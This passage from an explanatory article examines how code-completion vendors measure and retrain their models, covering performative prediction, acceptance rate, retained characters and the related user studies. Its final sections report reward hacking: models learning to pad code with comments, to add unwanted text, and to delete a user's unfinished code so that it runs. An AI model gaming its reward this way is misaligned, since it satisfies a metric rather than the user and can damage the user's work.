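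A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that the stable model brings about. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that it would bring about itself.

The stable prediction and the optimal one can differ. Suppose the bank measures its error by the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for a repayment). The stable prediction of 75% then has a performative risk of 0.1875, while the optimal prediction of 83.3% has a risk of 0.1833. The optimal prediction overestimates the default rate, which is only 76.7%, but its performative risk is lower because the high interest rate pushes a few more people into default, making the group more uniform and easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative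 Prediction*, which shares its main title with the original paper, use the term *steering* for lowering the loss by changing people instead of fitting predictions to them as they are, as ordinary learning does.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε measures how strongly the model influences its data. When the parameters move some distance, the distribution of the data moves at most ε times that distance. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or parameters change. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary. If γ is above zero, the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upward everywhere like a bowl. Strong curvature keeps the best model from moving far when the data shifts a little. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance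 to the stable point by at most εβ ÷ γ.

In the bank example, ε is 0.2 and both β and γ are 2, so each round should reduce the distance to a fifth of its previous value. The successive predictions are 5, 1 and 0.2 percentage points below 75%, as expected.

Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues describe a model that predicts a number from 0 to 1, where the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Under retraining, the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable point exists.

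Filtered retraining satisfies the definitions but not the convergence condition. D(θ) is the distribution of suggestions that users accept from model θ. The loss is the log-loss, −log p(s), where p(s) is the probability the model gives to an accepted suggestion *s*. The average log-loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match each suggestion's share of the training data, as the filtered-retraining rule assumes they do.

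But log-loss is not strongly convex in the scores that a language model converts into probabilities. With two suggestions, its curvature is p(1 − p), where *p* is the probability of one of them. The curvature is 0.25 when both are equally likely, about 0.01 when *p* is 99%, and approaches zero as *p* nears 0 or 100%, so no positive γ satisfies the condition everywhere. The loss isn't even convex in the weights of a large neural network.

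The proof also relies on a pull toward one point, which the rule lacks. Each round multiplies the odds of a short suggestion against a long one by 2.4, whatever they were before. If one vendor starts at odds of 1:1 and another at 1:9, the first vendor's odds are still nine times the second's after any number of rounds.

### What filtered retraining leaves unchanged

We can find the stable points directly from the rule. Retraining leaves the model unchanged if, for every suggestion,

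p(s) = p(s) × a(s) ÷ A

where a(s) is the acceptance probability and A is the average acceptance rate. This is automatically true of a suggestion the model never produces. For every other suggestion, dividing by p(s) gives a(s) = A. So a model is stable exactly when users are equally likely to accept everything it still produces. Ferbach and colleagues found the equivalent condition for image generators: at a fixed point, all the outputs must have the same reward.

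A model that produces only one suggestion always meets this condition, so the example has three stable points of this kind, one for each suggestion. The long-only model is stable despite its 25% acceptance rate because the log contains nothing that users accepted more often.

However, only the short-only model withstands small disturbances. Suppose an update makes the long-only model produce the short suggestion 1% of the time. The odds of short to long start at 1:99 and grow 2.4-fold each round, so the short suggestion makes up most of the output after six rounds. If the short-only model instead produces the long suggestion 1% of the time, that share falls to 0.4% after one round and keeps shrinking. A medium-only model withstands small amounts of the long suggestion but not of the short one. Such disturbances are hard to avoid because language models give almost any text some small probability.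 If several suggestions tie for the highest acceptance, any mix of them is stable.

A stable point is *degenerate* if the model mostly makes trivial suggestions there. Whether retraining leads to one depends on what users accept most. Users would benefit if the model settled on suggesting constructor boilerplate, but much less if it settled on `return None`. The same model could do both in different contexts. The earlier evidence doesn't show how common the bad cases would be.

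### A perfect score for a poor model

The short-only model gives a probability of 1 to every suggestion that users accept from it. Its log-loss is −log 1 = 0, the lowest possible value, so the model is performatively optimal as well as stable. The same is true of the medium-only and long-only models. All three have zero performative risk, although they average 4.8, 16 and 50 accepted characters per suggestion shown, respectively.

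The performative risk fell from 1.07 (using natural logarithms) for the original mix of suggestions to 0.52 after five rounds. The loss halved largely because the accepted text became more uniform. This is steering, as in the bank example. A better optimisation method would not help the vendor, because the loss measures how well the model predicts accepted text and leaves out how much that text helps anyone.

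The vendor would also have trouble noticing that its model had settled on short suggestions. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), stability is easy to check, because the vendor only has to retrain on the current model's data and see whether anything changes. Checking optimality requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data it would itself produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never provides evidence against it. To find out what else users might accept, the vendor would have to show some of them suggestions from a different model.

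### When stability is the worst outcome

Retraining can end badly even when the loss measures the right thing. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a case where the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all. The data is a single number, z = εθ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ ÷ 2)θ²

The example is abstract, but we can give it a meaning for autocomplete. Let θ, from 0 to 1, be the effort a vendor puts into long suggestions, and let *z* be the attention users pay to them, which grows with that effort. The first term is the benefit when effort meets attention, and the second is the vendor's cost. With β = 1, γ = 2 and ε = 1.5, attention is 1.5θ and the loss is θ² − θz. Once users have responded to the vendor's effort, the performative risk is

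PR(θ) = θ² − 1.5θ² = −0.5θ²

The loss is lowest at full effort, where it equals −0.5. But a vendor that simply retrains treats users' current attention, *z*, as fixed. For a given *z*, the loss is lowest at θ = z ÷ 2, which is 0.75 times the previous effort.

| Round | Effort, θ | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 0.42 | −0.09 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 |

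Each reduction in effort looks right on the latest data, but users then pay less attention, which seems to justify the next reduction. Because ε = 1.5 is less than γ ÷ β = 2, the convergence condition holds, and retraining is guaranteed to reach the worst model. In this construction, the same happens whenever ε is between γ ÷ (2β) and γ ÷ β.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε ÷ γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Here L is 1 and the bound is 1.5, which is larger than the full distance from 0 to 1.

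The vendor in this example could find the best effort level by testing how users respond to different ones. The same kind of search would not help a vendor that uses filtered retraining, because the short-only model already scores perfectly on the training loss.

### Keeping the older data

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that once εβ ÷ γ is even slightly above 1, so that the convergence condition fails, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. No efficient method is known for that problem. Filtered retraining avoids this difficulty only because its rule is simple enough that we can list the stable points.

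*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids it more generally by letting a vendor choose at random among all the models trained so far. If the training method has *no regret*, meaning that its average loss over many rounds becomes no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight, this random mixture approaches stability however users respond to the models. The result covers the log-loss of simple models, which the earlier theorem did not, but it doesn't directly cover neural networks because the paper's methods need a convex loss.

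For some losses, a vendor can achieve no regret by retraining on all the data so far instead of only the latest round. In the example where predictions alternated between 0 and 1, they then settle close to one half, the optimal value.

Keeping old data helps less in the three-suggestion example. If the model trains on all past rounds with equal weight, after five rounds it produces the short suggestion 46% of the time, the medium one 44% and the long one 10%. Training on the latest round alone gave 74%, 24% and 1%. The drift is slower, but the short suggestion still gains in every round and eventually displaces the others. Farina and Perdomo point out that a stable model or mixture may not be optimal.

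### Adding human-written text

A vendor can move the stable point by including text that people wrote without the tool. Suppose the model produces only short and long suggestions, which users accept 60% and 25% of the time, and that 30% of the human-written examples are short. Let *p* be the share of short suggestions the model produces, and *h* the share of human text in the training data, counted in examples. The share of short suggestions in the accepted text is

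0.6p ÷ (0.6p + 0.25(1 − p)) = 0.6p ÷ (0.25 + 0.35p)

At a stable point, the mixture of human and accepted text must give back the same *p*:

p = 0.3h + (1 − h) × 0.6p ÷ (0.25 + 0.35p)

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 + 0.35p and collecting the terms gives a quadratic equation:

0.35p² − (0.35 − 0.495h)p − 0.075h = 0

With 20% human text, the equation becomes 0.35p² − 0.251p − 0.015 = 0. Its positive solution is p ≈ 0.77. The other solution is negative for any *h* above zero, so there is only one stable point.

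| Human text in training data | Short suggestions at the stable point | Acceptance rate | Accepted characters per suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60% | 4.8 |
| 10% | 88% | 56% | 10.1 |
| 20% | 77% | 52% | 15.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 43% | 27.2 |
| 80% | 35% | 37% | 34.0 |
| 100% | 30% | 36% | 36.4 |

(The first row is the stable point that withstands disturbances. The last column uses the earlier lengths of 8 and 200 characters.)

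Even a little human text prevents complete collapse, because it puts long examples back into every round. Keeping the model near the human mix of short and long examples takes much more human text. The acceptance rate falls with each row as the text per suggestion grows, so a vendor judging by acceptance would conclude that the human text is harmful.

The size of the acceptance gap now matters too. If users accepted short suggestions 41% of the time and long ones 40%, a model whose training data was 20% human text would settle at only 32% short suggestions. Without human text, even that small gap would eventually eliminate the long suggestions.

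The filter causes the shift away from the human mix. If the vendor trained on all the model's suggestions, accepted or not, any amount of human text would bring the share of short ones back to 30%. Ferbach and colleagues proved more generally that when people choose which outputs enter the training data, the human distribution is no longer a fixed point unless people like all the outputs equally. The average reward stays above its starting level, but the model remains within a bounded distance of the human data.

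### Does users' own writing change?

The calculation assumes that human text stays the same while the model changes. But people's files soon contain suggestions they have accepted, so a vendor that collects new files as human text will also collect some of its model's output. People may also start to write differently. Suppose the short share of the text counted as human moves halfway from its original 30% to the model's share of short suggestions. If half of the training data is counted as human, the stable point rises from 50% short to 64%, the same as if the vendor had cut human text to a third of the training data. If the text moves only a tenth of the way, the stable point is 52%.

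In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) tested whether suggestions change what people write. They asked 109 people to write 12 image captions each on a phone or other touchscreen, four with each of three keyboards, in varying order. One keyboard always offered three next words, one never offered any, and one offered them only when the model's confidence was high, which was about half the time. To compare the captions, the researchers counted a word as predictable if the model would have offered it before the writer typed its first letter, whether or not suggestions were switched on.

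| Suggestions | Words per caption | Predictable words | Unpredictable words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.6 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Always | 13.9 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Only when confident | 13.4 | 7.5 | 5.8 |

With suggestions always available, captions had about 1.1 fewer unpredictable words (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.6). Arnold and colleagues suspect that the keyboard sometimes led people to skip a word. For example, someone about to write "green tennis court" might see "tennis", tap it and leave out "green". An exploratory analysis found fewer adjectives, which fits this explanation. Showing suggestions only when the model was confident did not prevent the drop in unpredictable words.

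People still liked the suggestions. When asked which keyboard was most helpful for accuracy, specificity and speed, they gave 206 of 327 votes to the one that always showed suggestions. But captioning is an unusual task, and the keyboard used a small model that predates the current generation. Arnold and colleagues caution against assuming that commercial tools have effects of the same size.

Later experiments used large language models. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indian and 58 American participants wrote about subjects such as a favourite food or festival, some with inline suggestions from GPT-4o. With suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans, even when describing their own food and festivals. But the essays included accepted suggestions, so their greater similarity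 doesn't prove that the participants' own sentences changed.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. The researchers analysed 1,291 writing sessions, 829 of them with an assistant that argued either for or against social media. If the assistant raised a topic, the writer was more likely to cover it, even after the researchers controlled for directly accepted text. In separate interviews, writers described accepting suggestions that merely fitted what they had in mind. One said the suggestions "just kind of didn't contradict what I was going to say". The researchers made the assistant opinionated to make its influence easier to see, so an ordinary tool may have a weaker effect.

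*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* gives a rough idea of how small the change in wording can be. In this 2026 experiment, 47 people wrote with and without an AI suggestion. With the suggestion, the share of distinct words that appeared in both their text and the AI's rose from 9.3% to 10.8% (p = 0.050). Similarity in meaning also rose, from 0.64 to 0.68, but this could have been chance (p = 0.086). The effects came mainly from an analytical task where the AI supplied a complete answer, which is a stronger cue than a short autocomplete suggestion.

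These experiments all concern prose, and none of them retrained a model on what the participants wrote. They support the idea that suggestions can change what people write, but they don't measure how far that writing would move toward a model's output over repeated rounds of retraining. Code may behave differently, since a program's requirements limit how much a programmer can leave out.

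## Measuring accepted characters and what survives editing

In October 2025, GitHub said that it had optimized the original Copilot for acceptance rate, and had later realized that this could favour many simple, short suggestions. Users had also told the company that its target did not match what they needed. GitHub therefore began to optimize for *accepted and retained characters* as well, along with "code flow" and other measures that it did not define. Unlike the acceptance rate, a count of retained characters gives a long accepted suggestion more weight than a short one, and gives no weight to text that the user soon deletes.

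GitHub said that suggestions could drift toward being short, but published no figures on how short Copilot's had become. It did report that its new model had 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative increases, and GitHub counted characters per suggestion shown, each acceptance left about 7% more text in the file than before (1.20 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 1.07). More of the gain would then have come from users accepting more often than from keeping more text each time. GitHub also cut the delay by 35%, which probably helped, since one of Meta's speed improvements had raised acceptance without any change of target.

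GitHub kept acceptance rate as a measure in its A/B tests, alongside retained characters, the share of completions shown and the delay. When GitHub described its reinforcement learning rewards, it grouped them under quality, relevance and helpfulness and did not mention retained characters, so it may use that measure only to choose between finished models. If so, a user's deletions might influence which model GitHub releases without entering the training data.

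GitHub gave no formula and did not say how long text must stay in the file to count as retained. Microsoft's *Moves ARC telemetry tracking to core*, a change to the public source code of Visual Studio Code, shows one way to count accepted and retained characters. When the user accepts a suggestion, the counter marks the characters it adds. Marked characters that the user later deletes or overwrites are removed from the count, and after a delay the editor checks how many remain. If a programmer accepts `return total / count`, which has 20 characters, and then replaces `count` with `n`, 15 remain. If she cuts the line and pastes it into another function, the counter appears to treat this as a deletion followed by new typing, and the count drops to zero even though she kept the code.

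Nothing links this counter to the figures GitHub published in October 2025. In its later technical report on Copilot, which described the experiment with gradually revealed suggestions, Microsoft counted characters that were still there after 30 seconds, but GitHub may have used a different delay.

### Counting characters instead of acceptances

Three years earlier, GitHub's own researchers had warned in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) that a vendor could raise the acceptance rate by cutting each suggestion in half and offering the halves one after the other. If a programmer accepts three of ten 100-character suggestions, her acceptance rate is 30% and she accepts 300 characters. If the tool cuts the suggestions in half, she accepts both halves of the same three and rejects the first half of the other seven. Her acceptance rate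 rises to 46% (6 of 13), but she still accepts 300 characters.

The total number of accepted characters doesn't change, so this trick wouldn't fool a vendor that counted them. But a total also rises when a user simply works longer, so vendors divide it by something. Dividing by suggestions shown has the drawback that a tool can raise its average by showing fewer suggestions. Codeium, a coding assistant that was later renamed Windsurf, divided by every chance the tool had to make a suggestion. Nick, in *The Golden Metrics*, a post on Codeium's blog, calls the result *characters per opportunity* and breaks it into five factors:

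characters per opportunity = attempt rate × feedback rate × acceptance rate × tokens per acceptance × characters per token

An opportunity arises whenever the user does something in the editor, such as typing or deleting a character.

| Factor | Meaning | How a vendor could sacrifice it for a higher acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | Share of opportunities at which the tool tries to make a suggestion | Make no attempt where users accept less often |
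| Feedback rate | Share of attempts that reach the user | Spend longer on each suggestion, so that many arrive too late, or hide the doubtful ones |
| Acceptance rate | Share of shown suggestions that users accept | |
| Tokens per acceptance | Length of accepted suggestions | Cut every suggestion at the end of the line |
| Characters per token | Conversion from the model's units to characters | None, since it depends on how the model divides up text |

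Ziegler and colleagues published enough data to work out a similar figure for Copilot in early 2022. Over four weeks, the average user in their study saw suggestions at 1,872 of 13,085 opportunities (14.3%) and accepted 504 of them (26.9%), averaging 51.3 characters each. Multiplying the two rates by the average length gives about 2.0 accepted characters per opportunity. If GitHub had added a strict display filter that halved the number of suggestions shown and raised the acceptance rate to 40%, the figure would have fallen to about 1.5 at the same average length. It would have reflected the loss of useful suggestions, even as the acceptance rate rose.

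Nick reports 1.78 characters per opportunity for Codeium at the end of a line, 0.30 in the middle of a line, and 1.27 overall, which includes some opportunities that Codeium could not classify. Users accept mid-line suggestions less often, so Codeium could have raised its acceptance rate by dropping them. About a third of opportunities fall in the middle of a line, so by these figures it would have lost about 0.1 characters per opportunity, or 8% of the total.

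Codeium trained a model with 60% more weights than its predecessor, and in an A/B test the acceptance rate rose by several percentage points. But the larger model was slower, and so many of its suggestions arrived after the user had moved on that characters per opportunity fell. Because of this drop, Codeium used the model only after reducing the delay, partly through quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision.

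Nick also accuses Codeium's rivals of sacrificing the other factors. He claims that Copilot showed too few suggestions, that Sourcegraph's Cody was too slow, that Tabnine cut its suggestions short, and that only Codeium made suggestions in the middle of a line. He is a competitor and gives no measurements, although Copilot's contextual filter did skip some requests. He admits that Codeium didn't know its rivals' figures at line ends, but believes they were lower than its own.

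Copilot's 2.0 is higher than any of Codeium's figures, but the two companies count opportunities differently. GitHub counted only moments that its software classified as possibly appropriate for a completion, which excluded, for example, those when the cursor was in the middle of a word. Codeium counted every action. Dividing by fewer opportunities gives Copilot a higher result for the same amount of accepted text. Nick proposes characters per opportunity as the definitive measure for comparing products, but it can't reliably compare them until vendors agree on what an opportunity is.

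His claim that nobody can game the measure is also too strong. In the time-saved formula, accepted characters roughly represent the acceptance probability multiplied by the writing time, but they leave out the time spent checking. A 200-character suggestion that users accept 5% of the time averages 10 accepted characters, about twice as many as the 8-character suggestion they accept 60% of the time. But users have to read and reject the long suggestion 19 times out of 20.

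Nick still wants vendors to pay attention to the acceptance rate. He argues that developers enjoy pressing Tab and judge a tool by how often they can, even if the amount of text matters more. Among settings with equal characters per opportunity, he would choose the one with the highest acceptance rate, and he would give up a little text for a large rise in acceptance. In his deliberately extreme example, giving up one character per opportunity raises the acceptance rate by 25 percentage points, but giving up a second raises it by only 10.

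### Longer suggestions at the same acceptance rate

Cognition, the company that took over Windsurf, applied similar reasoning to its autocomplete model in February 2026. Its *Windsurf Tab v2* warns that if a vendor raises its acceptance rate by holding back doubtful suggestions, it could end up with a "Captain Obvious" model that makes a suggestion once an hour. Cognition therefore kept the frequency of predictions constant and tried to put more code in each one.

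The post reports an average of 54% more characters per prediction at the same acceptance rate. If accepted and rejected suggestions grew by the same percentage, users got 54% more text from the same number of Tab presses. The gain was smaller if rejected suggestions grew more, which is plausible because longer suggestions have more chances to contain an error. The post's title gives a range of 25% to 75% more accepted code, which probably reflects the different settings the product offers.

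The acceptance rate could stay level because the model improved along with the target. Before training the new model with reinforcement learning, Cognition cut the instructions at the start of the prompt by 76%, described the cursor's position more clearly, and added context from related files. A more accurate model can write more lines before it makes a mistake. Asking the old model for longer text would presumably have lowered the acceptance rate.

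In Cognition's interviews, users also disagreed about how much a model should attempt. Some called a model too aggressive, while others called the same model not bold enough. Cognition responded with a setting that lets each user choose the level of "aggression". This fits the time-saved formula, in which the best length varies from user to user, so a model tuned for the average user will annoy both those who want longer suggestions and those who want shorter ones.

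Cognition reported these figures about its own product. It does not report the acceptance rate, the number of users, a margin of error or how much of the longer text users kept.

### Checking whether the text is still there

Accepted characters also include text that the user deletes ten seconds later. This happens a lot because developers often accept a suggestion before reading it properly. In a 2022 study, Ziegler and colleagues checked each accepted Copilot suggestion after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. They recorded whether the text was unchanged and whether it was mostly unchanged, meaning that its *Levenshtein distance* from the original was below 33%. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, here presumably divided by the length.

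If the programmer changes `return total / count` to `return total / n`, the suggestion fails the first test. It passes the second, because deleting four letters of `count` leaves `n`, which makes the distance 4, or 20% of the suggestion's 20 characters. A long suggestion that needs only a few repairs can still pass this looser test.

The average user's results were:

| Time after acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
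|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

After 30 seconds, users had changed 36% of accepted suggestions, two-thirds of the 54% they had changed by ten minutes. A vendor that checks only once, after 30 seconds, would therefore catch most of the immediate corrections but miss those a programmer makes after her tests reveal a mistake. A much later check would catch more of these, but it could also count rewrites that may have nothing to do with the suggestion, because, as Ziegler and colleagues note, an accepted suggestion eventually becomes just part of the code.

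The measure for Ansible Lightspeed, the tool for writing configuration files, also depends on which part of a suggestion the user changes. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* defines a *strong acceptance rate*, which counts an accepted suggestion only if the user doesn't delete it, edits less than half of it, and leaves its critical parts unchanged. In Ansible, the critical part is the module name, which determines what action the computer takes. If that name is wrong, the settings below it are probably wrong too.

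The study covered 62,099 suggestions to 3,910 people who had used the tool on more than one day. They accepted 40,938 suggestions, or 65.9%. They then deleted 7,436 of these, rewrote at least half of another 2,713, and changed the module name in 306 that they otherwise edited only lightly. Excluding these, which make up about a quarter of the acceptances, leaves 30,483, a strong acceptance rate of 49.1%. The researchers suspect that some users found the grey text hard to read and accepted suggestions to inspect them, or were trying out different prompts and discarding the answers.

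The rule about module names is sometimes too strict. Users changed the name in 1,710 accepted suggestions, and in 346 of these they replaced the full name with its shorter form, which refers to the same module. They often left the rest of the suggestion almost untouched. The rule counts these suggestions as rejections even though they were right.

A survival check alone does not correct the preference for short text, and can even strengthen it. Few people go back to delete a closing bracket. To see the effect, take the three suggestions from the retraining example and assume that users keep 95% of the short ones they accept, 85% of the medium ones and 60% of the long ones. (These figures are invented, and they treat each suggestion as either kept whole or deleted whole.)

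| Measure, per suggestion shown | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| Accepted and kept | 57% | 34% | 15% |
| Accepted characters | 4.8 | 16 | 50 |
| Accepted and retained characters | 4.6 | 13.6 | 30 |

Users accept the short suggestion 2.4 times as often as the long one, but accept and keep it 3.8 times as often. A model retrained only on surviving suggestions would therefore drift toward short ones faster than a model retrained on all accepted suggestions. Counting accepted characters instead puts the long suggestion ahead by about 10 to 1, and counting only the characters that survive editing reduces that lead to about 7 to 1. Both corrections are needed, because counting characters offsets the advantage of short text and checking survival limits the credit for long text that users delete.

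The pull toward long text can also be too strong. GitHub found that an early version of its new model wrote overly long completions during reinforcement learning.

### The share of code that comes from the tool

Some vendors instead measure how much of the finished code came from their tool. Nick calls this *percentage of code written*. When a user commits code (saves a set of changes to the project's history), Codeium records whether each new character came from an accepted suggestion. He reports that 44.6% of the new code that Codeium's users committed came from Codeium. JetBrains measured a similar share in the filter experiments described earlier and found a loss that the acceptance rate had not shown.

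The measured share is lower than the share calculated from characters per opportunity. If the tool writes 1.27 characters for each one the user types, it should write 1.27 ÷ 2.27, or 56%, of the code. The measured share is lower because users edit and delete what they accept, and because some code comes from other sources, such as the editor's older completion menus. Nick considers this a reason to keep both measures. If a programmer takes a method name from the editor's menu, the share of code from Codeium falls, although Codeium might have suggested the same name.

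Microsoft collects comparable data in Visual Studio Code. The editor labels each piece of inserted text by its origin, such as a completion, a chat assistant, the user's own typing or an automatic formatter. It reports the totals for five-minute windows and for longer periods, which end when the user commits or switches branches, or after ten hours. The totals for the longer periods come closest to showing what ends up in the project.

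Matt, another writer at Codeium, questioned such percentages in *Why You Should Not Trust All the Numbers You See*, arguing that a line in a large, old code base is worth more than a line in a student's homework and that averaging obscures the difference. A tool that writes 60% of the code for students may be less useful than one that writes 30% for engineers maintaining a bank's software. The share also depends on how much of a person's work is boilerplate, so it is more reliable for tracking the same team over time than for comparing products.

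The companies that buy these tools have also become interested in how long accepted code survives. In LeadDev's *The rise* (2025), the technology chiefs of two software companies describe the acceptance rate as a useful early sign that developers were using the tools, but a poor guide to the tools' value. Engineering leaders quoted there want to know how long AI-generated code stays in the code base. Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog also warns that developers may accept more suggestions just to look productive if their managers watch the rate. Such acceptances would mislead any vendor that trained on them, and checking later whether the code survived would catch only those that the developers delete.

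GitHub shows its customers the acceptance rate and the number of lines that Copilot suggested, added or deleted, according to GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics*. "Lines added" reflects the size of what developers accept, but it counts code as it enters the editor, before they can edit or delete it.

The measures differ in what they reward and in what they overlook:

| Measure | Does longer text count for more? | Does later deletion lower it? | Does hiding useful suggestions lower it? | Published figure |
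|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | No | No | Often not | 26.9% for Copilot in 2022 |
| Strong acceptance rate | No | Yes | Often not | 49.1% for Ansible Lightspeed |
| Characters per prediction | Yes | No | Often not | Up 54% for Windsurf Tab v2 |
| Characters per opportunity | Yes | No | Yes | 1.27 for Codeium |
| Accepted and retained characters | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the vendor divides by | Up 20% for Copilot in 2025 |
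| Percentage of code written | Yes | Yes, before the commit | Yes | 44.6% for Codeium |

None of them subtracts the time users spend reading suggestions they reject.

### Which measure matches how productive users feel

The main published evidence in favour of the acceptance rate comes from Ziegler and colleagues. In February and March 2022 they emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were using a free preview of Copilot, and matched 2,047 responses, about 12%, to four weeks of usage data. Respondents rated twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and others covered frustration, mental effort and finishing tasks faster. The researchers averaged each person's ratings into one score and tested how closely each usage measure correlated with it, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

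| Usage measure | Correlation with the survey score |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.24 |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, per suggestion shown | 0.23 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds, per suggestion shown | 0.21 |
| Accepted characters per opportunity | 0.19 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes, per suggestion shown | 0.17 |
| Accepted characters per suggestion shown | 0.17 |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, per accepted suggestion | 0.07 |
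| Characters per accepted suggestion | 0.03 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes, per accepted suggestion | 0.00 |

Acceptance rate had the highest correlation. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the survival measures to do better. Their explanation was that programming is more than typing. A suggestion that a programmer rewrites may have given her a useful template, while a perfect but obvious line saves her only a few keystrokes. If they are right, a survival check undervalues suggestions that help people think, and a looser test such as "mostly unchanged" only partly corrects this.

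But the acceptance rate's correlation is only slightly higher than that of the best survival measure, 0.24 against 0.23. With about 1,780 people, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.02, and Ziegler and colleagues do not report a test of the difference. The correlations near zero come from measures that divide by the number of suggestions accepted instead of the number shown. A user who accepted one suggestion all month and kept it would score 100% on such a measure, so it makes sense that these scores didn't track how useful people found the tool.

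The lower correlations for accepted characters are better evidence against counting text. People who accepted more characters per suggestion felt more productive, but the link was weaker than for the acceptance rate, perhaps partly because a few very long acceptances can greatly change a person's average. Accepted characters per hour still improved the prediction slightly when the researchers used them alongside the acceptance rate (p = 0.04). The study counted characters at acceptance and suggestions that survived editing, but it did not test accepted and retained characters, the measure GitHub later adopted.

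Even the best measure had a correlation of only 0.24 with the survey scores, which accounts for less than 6% of their variation. The scores measure how productive people felt, which may differ from how much they got done. Ziegler and colleagues cite another study in which programmers liked Copilot but finished their tasks no faster.

The study also compared people using the same system. Some accepted more suggestions because Copilot suited their work, for example because they wrote JavaScript or Python, where acceptance rates were higher. Naturally, these people also found the tool more useful. A vendor can't assume from this that changing the model to raise acceptance will make users more productive. Matt calls that assumption a common misreading of the study, since the link between acceptance and productivity holds only if everything else stays equal. He points out that Codeium could reach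 an acceptance rate near 100% by showing only the semicolons at the ends of Java lines.

Ziegler and colleagues recommended the acceptance rate for comparing small changes to a model, but not as the only criterion of quality. They warned that it becomes less valid when a vendor significantly changes how the tool operates. Codeium used it in much the same way. Matt considers it a good internal signal when a company tracks one product over time and also watches the delay, the amount of text and the number of suggestions.

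## How the newer targets fail, and what corrects them

Suppose the vendor in the three-suggestion example trains on accepted characters instead of acceptances. The long suggestion then scores highest, even though users reject it three times in four. It averages 50 accepted characters per showing, compared with 16 for the medium suggestion and 4.8 for the short one. It would still score highest if users later deleted 40% of the long text they accepted.

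Filtered retraining would then move the model the other way. If the vendor weights each accepted suggestion by its length, the shares change like this:

| Rounds of retraining | Short | Medium | Long | Acceptance rate | Accepted characters per suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 39.5% | 24.0 |
| 1 | 4% | 33% | 63% | 31.4% | 36.8 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 14.5% | 85% | 27.4% | 44.8 |
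| 3 | 0.1% | 5% | 95% | 25.8% | 48.2 |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 25% | 50 |

Whether this helps users depends on how long they spend reading. Suppose a programmer types 4 characters a second and reads suggested code at 20 characters a second. Each time the long suggestion appears, it saves her an average of 0.25 × 50 − 10 = 2.5 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for the medium one and 0.8 for the short one. But if she later deletes 40% of the long text she accepts, it saves only 7.5 seconds of typing for every 10 seconds of reading, so she loses an average of 2.5 seconds, not counting the time spent deleting. The long suggestion still ranks first by retained characters.

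### Comments, unwanted repairs and avoided edits

When GitHub trained the Copilot completion model it released in 2025, an early version over-optimized for longer completions during reinforcement learning and added too many comments. Comments are an easy way to lengthen code because they rarely cause a syntax error or fail a test, and a model that grades the code may wrongly rate them as helpful. GitHub did not explain which part of its reward caused the problem, so a character count may not have been involved. It solved the problem by penalizing unnecessary comments.

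Training can also reward extra text when no users are involved. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*, trained models to predict the next line of a program. The reward was a score from 0 to 1 for how similar the model's text was to the real line. The model wrote six completions for each example, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Suppose the real line has 20 characters, and one completion contains it followed by 20 unwanted characters. If the score is the share of the longer text that needs no editing, this completion gets 0.5. If the other five are wrong lines that score 0.3, training reinforces the overlong one. Dai and colleagues therefore added a reward for writing exactly one line. This works when the right answer is always one line, but a product that also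 completes whole functions would need a different rule.

Rewarding code that runs can also teach a model to delete unfinished code. Cognition describes a simple case from reinforcement learning in which a user types `def`, which begins a function in Python. A lone `def` is a syntax error, and the quickest way to make the file runnable again is to delete it. Cognition blames a common assumption in training code models, that code should always work, which is often wrong while someone is typing. It considers this case easy to fix but says there are a thousand more like it.

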